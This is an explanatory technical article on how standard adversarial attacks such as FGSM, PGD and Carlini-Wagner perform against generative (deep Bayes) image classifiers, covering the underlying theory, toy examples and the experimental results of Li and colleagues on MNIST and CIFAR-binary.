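# How standard adversarial attacks perform against generative classifiers

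## What is a generative classifier, and what does a standard attack do to it?

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. On ordinary image-recognition networks, the alteration is often too small to see. In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, one of the stronger methods for finding such alterations, on generative classifiers, which have a different design. The changes it made to fool these classifiers were visible.

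That result may arise because generative classifiers are harder to fool, or because an attack tuned on ordinary networks works badly on them. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know what a generative classifier computes and how each attack uses that computation.

### Two kinds of classifier

Most image-recognition networks are discriminative classifiers. A discriminative classifier models $p(y|x)$, the probability of a label $y$ given an input $x$, and nothing else: it can separate cats from dogs without any account of what cats look like in general. A generative classifier models $p(x|y)$, the distribution of inputs within each class. It has one probability density for cats and another for dogs, and it gets from these to a label by Bayes' rule. With $p(y)$ for how common each class is, and $p(x,y)=p(x|y)\,p(y)$ for the joint probability of input and label,

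$$p(y_c|x)=\frac{p(x|y_c)\,p(y_c)}{\sum_k p(x|y_k)\,p(y_k)}=\frac{\exp\left(\log p(x,y_c)\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left(\log p(x,y_k)\right)}=\operatorname{softmax}_c\left[\log p(x,y_c)\right].$$

The softmax on the right exponentiates a list of scores and divides each by the total. An ordinary network also ends in a softmax, which turns its logits (one score per class) into probabilities. Both kinds of classifier therefore take an image and produce a list of logits, and one can usually differentiate every step in between. Attack code written for ordinary networks requires nothing else, so Li and colleagues could use attacks from CleverHans, a public library, without modifying them.

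Each logit in a generative classifier estimates $\log p(x,y)$, so its absolute level carries information, whereas in an ordinary network only the gaps between logits matter. Suppose photographs of cats usually score around −300 under the cat density, and an odd image scores −900 for "cat" and −920 for "dog". The image is extremely improbable under either class, but the softmax uses only the gap of 20, so the output is "cat" with near certainty. A generative classifier therefore does not reject strange inputs unless someone adds a separate check.

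Any model that yields an estimate of $\log p(x,y)$ can serve. Four families matter here:

- A *variational autoencoder* decodes a short random code into an input, and its training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable lower bound on the log-likelihood.
- A *normalising flow* turns simple noise into an input through a chain of invertible steps, which makes the log-likelihood exactly computable.
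- An *energy-based model* assigns an energy to each pair of input and label, and lower energy means higher probability, up to a constant that is too costly to compute but cancels in the softmax.
- A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from noisy images, and its denoising error for a given class, averaged over noise levels, yields an ELBO for that class.

The logit is therefore usually an approximation. Li and colleagues used variational autoencoders and averaged over ten random codes per class. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) describes a classifier that uses each class's ELBO as its logit, assuming that all classes are equally common. If they are not, one adds $\log p(y)$ to each logit, as *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) points out. An attack on such a classifier differentiates an estimate of the quantity in Bayes'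 rule, and sometimes that estimate is random and changes from run to run.

### How large is a change?

Unless stated otherwise, the attacks below are white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights and can compute the gradient of its outputs with respect to the pixels. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label.

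To compare attacks one needs a measure of size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three in common use, for pixel values that run from 0 to 1:

- $L_0$ counts the pixels that changed, however much each of them changed.
- $L_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two images. Switching a single grey-scale pixel from fully off to fully on gives an $L_2$ size of 1.
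- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel value. It places no limit on how many pixels change.

An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031 on a 0-to-1 scale, lets every value move by up to eight steps. This is a usual budget for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The usual budget for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is 0.3, nearly ten times as large. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used both figures. MNIST allows a larger budget because each pixel is effectively either ink or no ink, and people can still read a digit when much of the image is grey. An attacker who may move every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, which no person or model can classify correctly.

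Perturbation sizes measured in different norms cannot be compared directly. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.3 gives an $L_2$ size of 8.4, while changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives about 1.7. None of the three norms closely matches human perception, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best.

### One step, then many

The simplest standard attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Take a loss $L(x,y)$ that is large when the classifier is wrong about the true label $y$, normally the cross-entropy $-\log p(y|x)$. Compute its gradient with respect to the input. Then move every pixel by the full budget $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient at that pixel:

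$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x,y)\right).$$

FGSM is based on a linear argument. If a score is a weighted sum $w^\top x$ over $n$ pixels, and the weights have average magnitude $m$, then moving each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$. A small change to each pixel can therefore change the score a lot when there are many pixels. For logistic regression, which is linear, FGSM is exact, meaning that no other change of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel increases the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with $\varepsilon=0.25$ to raise the error of a logistic regression that separated handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

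Applied to a generative classifier, the same formula has a readable gradient. Differentiating the cross-entropy of the softmax above gives, for two classes,

$$\nabla_x L(x,y_1)=p(y_2|x)\left[\nabla_x\log p(x,y_2)-\nabla_x\log p(x,y_1)\right].$$

The step makes the input more probable under the wrong class relative to the right one, but may leave it improbable under both. The generative form alone does not remove the linearity that FGSM relies on. Linear discriminant analysis, one of the oldest generative classifiers, models each class as a Gaussian with the same covariance. The difference between two of its logits is therefore linear in $x$, so with two classes FGSM is also exact for this model. If deep generative classifiers resist the attack, their resistance must come from the densities they learn.

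Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller stride. It starts from a random point inside the budget and then iterates

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\right)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and the projection $\Pi$ brings any pixel that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. On MNIST Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 within the budget of 0.3. Because the loss can have many local peaks, careful users restart from fresh random points and keep the most damaging result.

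Mądry and colleagues also gave a reason to trust PGD. They restarted it 100,000 times around single images and found that the maxima it reached were far apart but had similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher ones. The conjecture caught on, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still describes PGD with random restarts as the standard reference attack for $L_\infty$ robustness, alongside AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no hand-tuning. But the experiments behind the conjecture used discriminative networks, so they don't guarantee that the loss surface of a generative classifier, with its sampled codes and sums of log-densities, is equally well behaved.

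### The Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and search for an error within it. Carlini and Wagner turned this round and searched for the smallest change that produces an error. In its pure form the problem is to minimise the size of a perturbation $\delta$ subject to the condition that the classifier assigns $x+\delta$ to a target class $t$. Optimisers handle a yes-or-no condition of that kind badly, so Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a penalty. Their $L_2$ attack solves

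$$\text{minimise}\quad \|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\left(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\;-\kappa\right),$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The difference inside $f$ is the logit margin, the amount by which the target class trails the best of the others. It is positive while some other class is ahead, zero at the decision boundary, and negative past it. (A change of variables, with each pixel written as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w+1)$, keeps every value between 0 and 1.) On a generative classifier the margin is the difference of two log joint probabilities, so $f$ measures how many times more probable the image is together with its best competing label than together with the target, on a log scale.

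The constant $c$ sets the weight of the error relative to the distance. If $c$ is too small, the minimization keeps the input close to the original instead of moving it across the boundary, and the attack fails. If $c$ is too large, the first steps of gradient descent follow the steepest decrease in $f$ regardless of distance, and the final change is larger than necessary. When Carlini and Wagner tested this on an MNIST network, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but less efficiently. They therefore ran a binary search for the smallest $c$ that worked, with 20 rounds of up to 10,000 gradient steps each.

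A toy case shows why the attack ends where it does. Take two equally common classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of variance $\sigma^2$, with centres a distance $D$ apart, and attack the centre of the first cloud. After a move of length $s$ straight towards the second centre, the margin is $D(D/2-s)/\sigma^2$. With $\kappa=0$ the attack minimises

$$s^2+c\cdot\max\left(\frac{D\,(D/2-s)}{\sigma^2},\,0\right).$$

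For $c$ below $\sigma^2$, the minimum lies at $s=cD/2\sigma^2$, short of the boundary, and the attack fails. For any larger $c$, it lies exactly on the boundary, at $s=D/2$. Past that point the penalty is zero, so moving further only increases the distance term. The threshold at $\sigma^2$ depends on how steeply the logits change, so a value of $c$ that suits an ordinary network may be a poor choice for a generative classifier.

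The confidence parameter $\kappa$ sets how far the target class must lead before the penalty stops falling. In the toy case, the attack stops at $D/2+\kappa\sigma^2/D$ once $c$ is large enough. Carlini and Wagner normally set $\kappa$ to zero and raised it when they wanted examples that would also fool a second network. On a generative classifier, $\kappa$ is a log ratio of probabilities, so a lead of 5 means that the image is about 150 times as probable with the target label as with any other.

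With $\kappa=0$, a successful Carlini-Wagner example is almost a tie, meaning that the classifier scores two classes nearly equally. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) observe in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that such examples lie abnormally close to the decision boundary, whereas classifiers tend to mislabel PGD's examples with abnormally high confidence. For a generative classifier with equally common classes, a tie means that the image has equal density under both classes. Whether the image also looks like a tie to a person depends on how accurate the model's densities are.

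The attack is very effective on ordinary networks. Carlini and Wagner picked target classes at random and succeeded on every image, with a mean $L_2$ change of 1.76 on MNIST and 0.33 on CIFAR-10. They judged almost all the altered digits and all the altered CIFAR-10 images indistinguishable from the originals.

Decision-based attacks use only the label the classifier returns, not its gradients or logits. The best known is the Boundary Attack from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It starts from an image the classifier misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image, rejecting any step that restores the correct label.

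### What a result can prove

PGD is a fixed-budget attack, and its natural product is a robust accuracy: the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly when every image may change by up to $\varepsilon$. The Carlini-Wagner attack is a minimum-perturbation attack, and its natural product is a distance for each image. For the question of visibility the difference matters a good deal. PGD has no incentive to stop early, so how conspicuous its changes are depends largely on the budget that the experimenter chose. A visible change from PGD at 0.3 is no surprise on any classifier. The Carlini-Wagner attack has every incentive to keep the change small, and when it still leaves a visible one, either the classifier or the attack has to account for it. (One can also run a fixed-budget attack at a series of growing budgets and record the first success, which gives a rough distance.)

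Both kinds of attack can only give an upper bound on $r(x)$, the size of the smallest adversarial change to an image $x$. An attack that succeeds with a change of size $d$ proves that $r(x)\le d$, but the search may have missed a much smaller change that also works. An attack that fails proves nothing about $r(x)$. The accuracy that remains under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A lower bound on $r(x)$ requires a mathematical proof that no change below some size can work, an approach Carlini and Wagner call sound but substantially harder to carry out.

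In practice, attacks can overestimate a network's robustness. Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy on one of their MNIST networks under PGD with 40 steps and a single start, but 89.3% on the same network with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Even the Carlini-Wagner attacks do not always find the nearest adversarial example. On CIFAR-10, with the easiest target class for each image, the $L_\infty$ version made a mean change of 0.0092, while iterated FGSM needed only 0.0078.

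The clearest example is defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. It had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded on every image, and on MNIST the mean $L_2$ change they needed was only about a quarter larger than on an undefended network. Small adversarial changes had existed, but the earlier attacks had failed to find them. An attack can fail in this way because it takes too few steps or uses a bad choice of $c$. It can also fail because of gradient masking, a property of a model that makes its gradients useless to an attacker even though small adversarial changes exist.

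So when the Carlini-Wagner attack fools a generative classifier with visible changes to an image, we still need more evidence to conclude that smaller changes would not fool it.

### Generative models that only clean the input

Some defences use a generative model without being generative classifiers. They use the model to remove adversarial noise from the input, then pass the cleaned image to an ordinary discriminative network. DefenseGAN, for example, "de-noises" the image with a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to produce realistic images by training against a second network that learns to detect fakes. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a later attack broke DefenseGAN by searching among the images that its generative model can produce.

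Such purification is based on the idea that adversarial images lie off the data manifold, the thin region of input space where natural images are found, and that cleaning moves them back onto it. But a discriminative network still classifies the cleaned image, with whatever weaknesses it had before. Li and colleagues object that the cleaner and the network may rely on different features, so an image can count as natural under the cleaner's model and still be misclassified by the network. A generative classifier instead uses the same density to model the images and to choose the label.

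An attacker also handles the two differently. Against purification, the attacker has to get a gradient through the cleaning step. Tramèr and colleagues note that when this step is hard to differentiate, it often works to run it as normal but compute the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. A generative classifier has no cleaning step, so the attacker attacks the log-densities directly.

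Some systems combine generative and discriminative parts. For the full ten-class CIFAR-10 task, Li and colleagues fitted their generative classifiers to features from VGG16, a standard discriminative network, rather than to pixels. These classifiers model the density of the features, so each image must pass through VGG16 before they can classify it.

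## Why would a generative classifier force an attack to make visible changes?

The case for expecting visible changes starts from the off-manifold conjecture, which also underlies purification and holds that adversarial examples lie far from the data manifold. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) traces the idea to Nguyen and colleagues, who studied "garbage" images that look like nothing in particular but that a network labels confidently. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that such images have low probability under the data distribution. If so, a model of the joint density $p(x,y)$ ought to be more robust, because a low $p(x)$ would identify them. They thought this remedy impractical because the generative models of the time did not scale to large collections of photographs.

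Li and colleagues applied this idea to classification. A discriminative network trains only on natural inputs, so training doesn't constrain its behaviour off the manifold, and its decision boundary may pass very close to the data without reducing accuracy. The logits of a generative classifier roughly measure how near an input is to each class's manifold. If an attack pushes a photograph of a cat off the cat manifold in some arbitrary direction, the photograph gets no nearer to the dog manifold. The logits for "cat" and "dog" should then fall by similar amounts, and the label should stay the same. To change the label, the attack has to bring the image closer to the dog manifold than to the cat manifold. That normally takes a large change in pixel space, so people should see it, and the image should start to look like a dog.

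Recent work still uses this reasoning. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) describes a training penalty on how far attacked inputs drift from their class's manifold, which is represented by a class-conditional generator. But the reasoning depends heavily on the two logits falling by *similar amounts*, as two small examples with invented numbers will show.

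### An example where the argument works

Suppose every input has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, but all natural inputs lie on the axis $x_2=0$, which is the data manifold. The first class is centred at (0,0) and the second at (4,0), each with a standard deviation of 1 along the axis.

A generative classifier that models each class as a round Gaussian of spread 1 puts its boundary at $x_1=2$, a distance of 2 from the first centre. (A round Gaussian overstates the spread in $x_2$ equally for both classes, so the error cancels in Bayes' rule.) A discriminative classifier could instead have the boundary $x_1+10x_2=2$. Both classifiers give every point on the axis the same label, and both mislabel about 2.3% of natural inputs. But the discriminative boundary is only $2/\sqrt{101}\approx 0.199$ from the first centre, and the shortest attack on it ends at roughly (0.02, 0.20), slightly off the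 axis. At that point the generative classifier still favours the first class by 7.9 nats (units of the natural logarithm), compared with 8 at the centre.

The two rules have the same test accuracy, and training may not select between them either. Since $x_2$ is zero for every training input, the training loss has no gradient with respect to the weight on $x_2$, and plain gradient descent leaves that weight at its initial value. In two dimensions, that weight is unlikely to start ten times as large as the other. But an image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and small weights on many unused directions add up, as in the linear argument behind FGSM.

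Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, proved a general version of this for the Bayes-optimal classifier, a generative classifier that uses the true class densities, so no other rule can be more accurate. If two classes are round Gaussians with equal variance, and their centres are far apart compared with the spread, then for almost all points this classifier withstands any perturbation smaller than half the distance between the centres, in any number of dimensions. To illustrate this, they built two classes from noisy copies of two face photographs, one per class, with 49,152 values in each image. Fooling the optimal classifier took large, meaningful changes to the image, while small changes fooled a convolutional network trained on the same data.

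### An example where it fails

Keep $x_1$ as before, but let the fitted densities differ slightly in $x_2$, with a mean of 0 for the first class, a mean of 0.02 for the second, and a spread of 0.01 for both. If the classes are equally common, the log-ratio that decides the label is, for $x_1=0$,

$$\log\frac{p(x|y_1)}{p(x|y_2)}=8+\frac{(x_2-0.02)^2-x_2^2}{2\times 0.01^2}=10-200\,x_2.$$

At the first centre, the log-odds for the correct class are 10 nats, or odds of about 22,000 to 1. They fall by 200 nats per unit of $x_2$, so they reach zero at $x_2=0.05$, and any larger $x_2$ flips the label. Although this classifier is entirely generative, it takes only a quarter of the change that fooled the discriminative rule above to fool it.

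The attacked point looks unnatural under both classes. In $x_2$ it is five standard deviations from the first mean and three from the second. Its log density under the first class has dropped by 12.5 nats, and under the second it has gone from 10 to 12.5 nats below that class's peak. But Bayes' rule cancels any drop the two densities share, so the shared drop does not protect the label.

A separate density check could notice the attack. Li and colleagues propose rejecting any input whose $-\log p(x)$ exceeds the training average by a chosen number of standard deviations. Under the fitted model, only about one input in 270,000 from the first class has a class density as low as that of the attacked point, so any reasonable threshold would catch it. The off-manifold conjecture therefore gives better grounds for detecting attacks than for labelling attacked inputs correctly. (An attacker who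 knows about the check can of course try to pass it as well.)

The small difference in $x_2$ might come from a poor fit, in which case a better model would remove it. It might also be real, and then the classifier is Bayes-optimal and the vulnerability comes from the data. A second theorem by Richardson and Weiss covers real differences. It assumes that each class consists of thin Gaussian sheets, all equally thick and with the same spreads along the sheet. As the thickness goes to zero, the optimal classifier withstands, at almost every point, any perturbation smaller than half the smallest gap between sheets of different classes. In the example the gap is 0.02, and with a spread of $\sigma$ in $x_2$ the boundary is $0.01+400\sigma^2$ away, which shrinks towards half the gap as $\sigma$ goes to zero. So the theorem guarantees visible changes only where the gap is large enough to see.

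Unequal thickness is worse because, if one class is thin in some direction and the other is broad, a small step in that direction reduces the thin class's density to almost nothing and hardly changes the broad one's. Richardson and Weiss prove for two Gaussians that, as the thin class gets thinner, almost every point in it comes arbitrarily close to the optimal boundary.

They also tested this on realistic images. They fitted mixtures of Gaussians to each class of a set of face photographs or handwritten digits, then drew new images from the fitted models, so they knew the true densities exactly. When the task was to tell male from female faces and the components were equally thin, an attack needed a mean $L_2$ change of 3.3 to fool the optimal classifier. After they added one much broader component to each class, a mean change of 0.9 was enough. On these face images, mean changes of around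 3 were obvious and those below 1.5 were almost impossible to see, so a nearly invisible change can fool a generative classifier even when its densities are exactly right.

The same experiments support generative classifiers when the data are favourable. Richardson and Weiss trained convolutional networks on 15 datasets with equally thin components, and every network was more vulnerable than the optimal classifier. For smiling against unsmiling faces, the mean change needed to fool the network was 0.86, compared with 3.14 for the optimal classifier, and training on up to a million images brought no significant improvement. But they also tested a support vector machine with a radial kernel, a discriminative method that scores an input by its distance from training examples. Fooling it took a mean change of 2.23, so much of the robustness was available without modelling the densities.

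### Errors that lie on the manifold

The attacks so far have left the manifold, as conjectured, but an attack doesn't have to do so. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also cited as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. It consists of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Inputs are uniform over each sphere, and the radius determines the class. Their attack is a version of PGD that rescales the input to its original radius after every step, so the altered input keeps its true class and is exactly as probable as the original.

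A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. The attack still found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues explain this with a theorem about the inner sphere. If any classifier mislabels a share $\mu$ of that sphere, with $0 < \mu \le 1/2$, the average distance from a random point on it to the nearest error is at most of order $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 1% errors and $n=500$, this is about 0.10. The distance is small because most of the area of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator. The average distance to the errors is largest when they form a cap around one pole, and even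 a cap with 1% of the area reaches nearly to the equator.

The theorem holds however the classifier works, so it applies to any generative classifier that makes some errors. But errors on the spheres are avoidable. Gal and Smith point out that a model with built-in rotation invariance could label both spheres perfectly after seeing one point from each. They prove more generally that an idealised model has no adversarial examples if it shares all the invariances of the data and gives low confidence far from valid inputs. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method, which uses a modest amount of data to produce a classifier that is near-perfect on the spheres even under attack. A generative classifier that modelled the distribution of the radius would presumably also be near-perfect under attack.

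The bound also doesn't carry over to MNIST. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance was only 1.3. So digit classifiers could become much more robust without becoming more accurate.

### A near-perfect model with no guarantee

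*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen et al., 2019) argues that the spheres example is inconclusive for generative classifiers. When a model misclassifies a point on the manifold, its density for the correct class may be too low without its density for the other class being too high. The total density is then low, so a density check rejects the input. The paper also notes that no input on the spheres can belong to both classes, so a model that prefers the wrong class anywhere gives positive probability to pairs of input and label that never occur. This makes a standard measure of the model's distance from the data infinite, so in a strict sense the model is not close to the truth.

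Li and colleagues argue that if $p(x,y)$ approximates the data well, an input that passes the density check must lie near the manifold of its predicted class, so the label is right unless the input is ambiguous. Fetaya and colleagues disprove this for one natural meaning of "approximates well", a small Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model and the data distribution in both directions. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of two densities over draws from one of them, and it is zero only when the densities agree.

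Their counterexample has two equally common classes in $d$ dimensions:

- Class 0 puts a small share $\lambda_1$ of its inputs uniformly in the ball of radius 1, and the rest uniformly in the thin shell between radius 1 and $1+\Delta$.
- Class 1 puts a much smaller share $\lambda_2$ in the same ball, and the rest in a distant shell between radius 2 and 3.

The model is exactly right about class 1. For class 0 it makes one simplification and spreads the probability evenly over the ball and the thin shell together. In high dimensions almost all the volume of a ball is close to its surface, so this changes little on average. Inside the ball, however, the true and the modelled probabilities of class 0 are

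$$p(0|x)=\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2},\qquad q(0|x)=\frac{1}{1+\lambda_2(1+\Delta)^d}.$$

The first is close to 1 when $\lambda_1$ is much larger than $\lambda_2$. The second is close to 0 when $\lambda_2$ is much larger than $(1+\Delta)^{-d}$, which is easy to arrange because that quantity shrinks exponentially with $d$.

The proof's conditions hold, for example, when $d=200$, $\Delta=0.1$, $\lambda_1=0.0002$ and $\lambda_2=0.000002$. Both KL divergences are then below 0.002 nats, and the model mislabels only one natural input in 10,000. But nearly half of all natural inputs lie in the thin shell, and a move of at most 0.1 takes any of them into the ball. By comparison, two random points in the shell are typically about 1.6 apart. In the ball, the true class is still 0 with 99% probability, but the model gives class 1 a probability of more than 99%. The density check does not help,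 because the model's density is about 380 times as high in the ball as in the shell.

Formally, for any tolerance on the KL divergences, any level of confidence and any size of perturbation, some data distribution and model in a high enough dimension allow such an attack to work on more than a third of inputs. In these attacks, the model labels the original input correctly and confidently, the true class does not change, and the attacked input has at least the median density. Fetaya and colleagues also rule out trivial cases, such as a distribution so compact that a perturbation of size $\Delta$ could cross all of it.

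This is an existence result about a specially constructed distribution and model, so it does not imply that a model trained on photographs would fail in this way. It does rule out any general guarantee based only on a small KL divergence. Guarantees for particular models, such as the bound for the analysis-by-synthesis classifier or the analysis of an optimal diffusion classifier, have to use more of the model's structure.

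The underlying difficulty is that the KL divergence is an average over probable inputs, whereas an attacker looks for the exceptions. Ordinary maximum-likelihood training has the same weakness, and Fetaya and colleagues show how little it rewards a correct label. The loss for a labelled image splits into two parts,

$$-\log p(x,y)=-\log p(x)-\log p(y|x).$$

With ten classes, a model that ignores the label altogether loses only $\log 10\approx 2.3$ nats on the second part, while the first part is thousands of nats. A model can therefore fit images very well and still have poor log-ratios between classes, which determine how much an attack has to change an image.

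## What happened when standard attacks were run on deep Bayes classifiers?

Only experiments can show how good a trained model's log-ratios are. Li and colleagues built seven classifiers, four generative and three discriminative, from nearly the same components and ran the same attacks on all of them. Differences in the results should therefore come mainly from how each model factorises its probabilities. They call the generative ones deep Bayes classifiers because each uses a deep generative model in place of the naive Bayes assumption that pixels are independent within a class.

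### Seven arrangements of image, label and code

Every model links the image $x$, the label $y$ and a hidden code $z$, which has 64 dimensions for digit images and 128 for photographs. In each model's three-letter name, the first letter is G for generative or D for discriminative, the second is F for fully connected or B for bottleneck, and the third is the variable the model starts from.

| Model | Joint distribution $p(x,z,y)$ |
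|---|---|
| GFZ | $p(z)\,p(y\mid z)\,p(x\mid z,y)$ |
| GFY | $p(y)\,p(z\mid y)\,p(x\mid z,y)$ |
| GBZ | $p(z)\,p(y\mid z)\,p(x\mid z)$ |
| GBY | $p(y)\,p(z\mid y)\,p(x\mid z)$ |
| DFX | $p(x)\,p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid z,x)$ |
| DFZ | $p(z)\,p(x\mid z)\,p(y\mid z,x)$ |
| DBX | $p(x)\,p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid z)$ |

A fully connected model links the image and label both directly and through the code, while a bottleneck model links them only through the code. The bottleneck model's 64-number code must therefore contain all the information in a digit that is relevant to its label.

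In DFX and DBX, the factor $p(x)$ is the same for every label and cancels in Bayes' rule, so the predicted label does not depend on how natural the image is. DFZ is a hybrid that models the image but computes the label from the image and code with an ordinary network. GBZ also has a discriminative component. Its image decoder $p(x|z)$ does not receive the label, so the label appears only in $p(y|z)$, a small network that predicts it from the code. Tramèr and colleagues later attacked this network.

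Li and colleagues added an eighth classifier, a Bayesian neural network (BNN), which switches off random units at prediction time and averages the results of several passes. Earlier work had found BNNs more robust than ordinary networks. This one had twice as many channels as the other classifiers.

To get $p(x,y)$ from one of the generative models, one has to integrate over all possible codes, which nobody can do exactly here. Li and colleagues estimate the integral by importance sampling. For each candidate label $y_c$, an encoder network $q(z|x,y_c)$ proposes $K=10$ codes that might explain the image if that label were right, and the classifier computes

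$$\log p(x,y_c)\approx\log\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p(x,z_k,y_c)}{q(z_k|x,y_c)}.$$

Dividing by $q$ corrects for the encoder drawing some codes much more often than the model itself would. With ten codes for each of ten labels, the classifier scores a hundred codes per digit image, and the ten resulting estimates are its logits. According to Tramèr and colleagues, who worked from the released source code, GBZ scores each code by taking its log-probability under the prior and subtracting three terms: the squared pixel error between the image and its reconstruction, the cross-entropy of the decoded label, and the code's log-probability under the encoder.

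### The test conditions

Li and colleagues attacked all 10,000 MNIST test digits. For natural images they used only two CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes and frogs, because GFZ and GFY labelled fewer than half of the images correctly on the full ten-class task. Even on two classes, the generative models were less accurate before any attack, scoring between 89.35% (GBZ) and 91.60% (GFZ), compared with 94.85% to 97.00% for the others. They therefore attacked only the 1,577 of 2,000 test images that all eight classifiers had labelled correctly. This makes the comparison fair on those images, but the accuracies below are higher than they would be on the full set.

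The three fixed-budget attacks were FGSM, PGD and the momentum iterative method. The momentum method takes repeated sign steps like PGD but accumulates the gradient over steps, so a single misleading gradient matters less. PGD and the momentum method each took 40 steps of 0.01. All three attacks ran at five $L_\infty$ sizes, from 0.1 to 0.5 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.2 on CIFAR-binary, a two-class photograph dataset. The minimum-perturbation attack was the $L_2$ version of Carlini-Wagner. The attacks were white-box, but the attacker did not know that a detector would inspect the inputs afterwards.

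### Results at fixed budgets

The table gives the percentage of images still classified correctly at one middling size for each dataset. (The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lies between two of the sizes tested, 0.02 and 0.05.)

| Classifier | MNIST 0.3, FGSM | MNIST 0.3, PGD | MNIST 0.3, momentum | CIFAR-binary 0.05, FGSM | CIFAR-binary 0.05, PGD | CIFAR-binary 0.05, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
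| GFZ | 38.9 | 7.7 | 9.0 | 81.8 | 67.7 | 58.1 |
| GFY | 46.5 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 80.7 | 67.9 | 59.5 |
| GBZ | 62.0 | 32.5 | 5.6 | 87.1 | 83.9 | 71.5 |
| GBY | 47.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 82.0 | 67.3 | 56.5 |
| DFX | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| DFZ | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| DBX | 58.1 | 6.0 | 19.7 | 50.7 | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| BNN | 40.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 58.5 | 19.7 | 18.7 |

On a subset of 1,000 digits, Li and colleagues report slightly lower accuracies under PGD at 0.3, with 4.0% for GFZ and 29.7% for GBZ. By either count, a standard attack at the usual MNIST budget makes GFZ misclassify more than nine digits in ten. Li and colleagues call generative classifiers "more robust" only in comparison with the discriminative models they tested, several of which PGD reduces to zero accuracy. They don't claim that generative classifiers are safe at this budget, and they explicitly decline to claim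 robustness to all possible attacks.

GBZ looks like an exception under PGD, where it still classifies 32.5% of the digits correctly, but its accuracy falls to 5.6% under the momentum attack, which has the same budget, number of steps and step size. PGD therefore missed a successful change within the budget for at least 26.9% of the digits. This is partly because GBZ draws new random codes each time it classifies an image. When Li and colleagues gave PGD access to the random codes, GBZ's accuracy at 0.2 fell from 57.4% to 35.5%.

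Each attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the fairest figure for each classifier is its lowest accuracy under any attack. On MNIST at perturbation size 0.3, that figure is 7.7% for GFZ, 5.6% for both GFY and GBZ, and 1.5% for GBY, compared with 6.0% for DBX, which is discriminative. At the smallest size, 0.1, the generative models keep between 79.6% and 86.7%, well ahead of DBX at 58.0%, but BNN keeps 82.0%. The generative models therefore beat DFX and DFZ easily on MNIST at moderate sizes, but none is far ahead of both DBX and BNN at every size.

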